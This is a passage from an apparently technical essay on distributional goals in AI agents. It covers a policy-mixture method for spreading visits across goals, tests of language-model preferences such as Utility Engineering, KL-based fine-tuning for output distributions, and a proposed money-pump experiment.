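With three goals, an agent that always stays at the same one scores 0.5, and an agent that divides its time equally among them scores 0.833, though both earn the same ordinary reward. The squared term makes the score strictly concave in the share of time spent at each goal, so this objective rewards mixing and violates independence, as a KL objective does.

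The method builds a collection of policies. In each round, it rewards the agent for visiting a goal by 1 minus that goal's current share, and gives no reward for visiting states that are not goals. It then trains a policy on these rewards and adds it to the collection. To act, the agent picks one policy at random and follows it for the whole run. A single run may therefore visit only one goal, even if visits are balanced across goals when averaged over many runs.

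Singh and colleagues first tried the method on a problem with seven states, three of them goals. It spread the agent's time evenly over the goals without reducing the reward. A rival method, whose target distribution was proportional to the exponential of the reward, also spent time in the other states. This follows from the target, under which each goal is only e times as probable as each other state, so the four other states together get about a third of the probability.

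They also ran the method seven times on each of four simulated robot tasks. It earned about as much reward as the best rival method and visited a wide range of goals. This is good evidence that designers can train agents to cover many outcomes, but these agents were trained to visit goals often and evenly rather than to match a particular distribution given to them.

### Testing the system's own preferences

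To find out whether a trained system has a distributional goal, researchers have to see how it chooses when its options change. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), did something close to this with language models. They asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes, fitted a utility to each outcome, and checked whether the models valued each lottery at its expected utility. Larger models came closer to doing so.

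An agent with an even target over two outcomes would rate a fair coin toss between them 0.693 nats above either one. A model that rates the toss at the average of the two shows no sign of such a target over those outcomes. But the models were answering hypothetical questions and may act differently when carrying out a task. A small average error could also hide occasional reversals. A more direct test would be to give a model the two choices in which the music program violated independence, and check whether its answers stay the same when the wording and order change.

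Researchers can also ask a model for a distribution. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues prompt language models repeatedly and check whether the outputs follow a desired distribution. They study gender, race and sentiment in texts about occupations, with targets such as real-world statistics or an even split.

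A test like this measures whether a model can produce a distribution, not whether it prefers one. A model that succeeds may only be following instructions, and one that fails may have the preference but lack the ability. Testers also need to allow for chance, since even a perfect sampler's answers in ten separate conversations usually won't split exactly evenly.

No one appears to have published an attempt to money-pump a system with an explicit distributional goal. The ticket pump would be simple to test on a music program. An agent that rescores its options and foresees doing so should pay the fee to keep the ticket it already owns, while one that keeps to its original plan should refuse. The result would be meaningful only if the experimenter included the fee in the agent's objective and first checked that the agent compensates when someone else changes the mix of songs. A language model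 trained with an ordinary KL penalty would be a poor subject, because its training target covers the texts it writes, not the songs that play.
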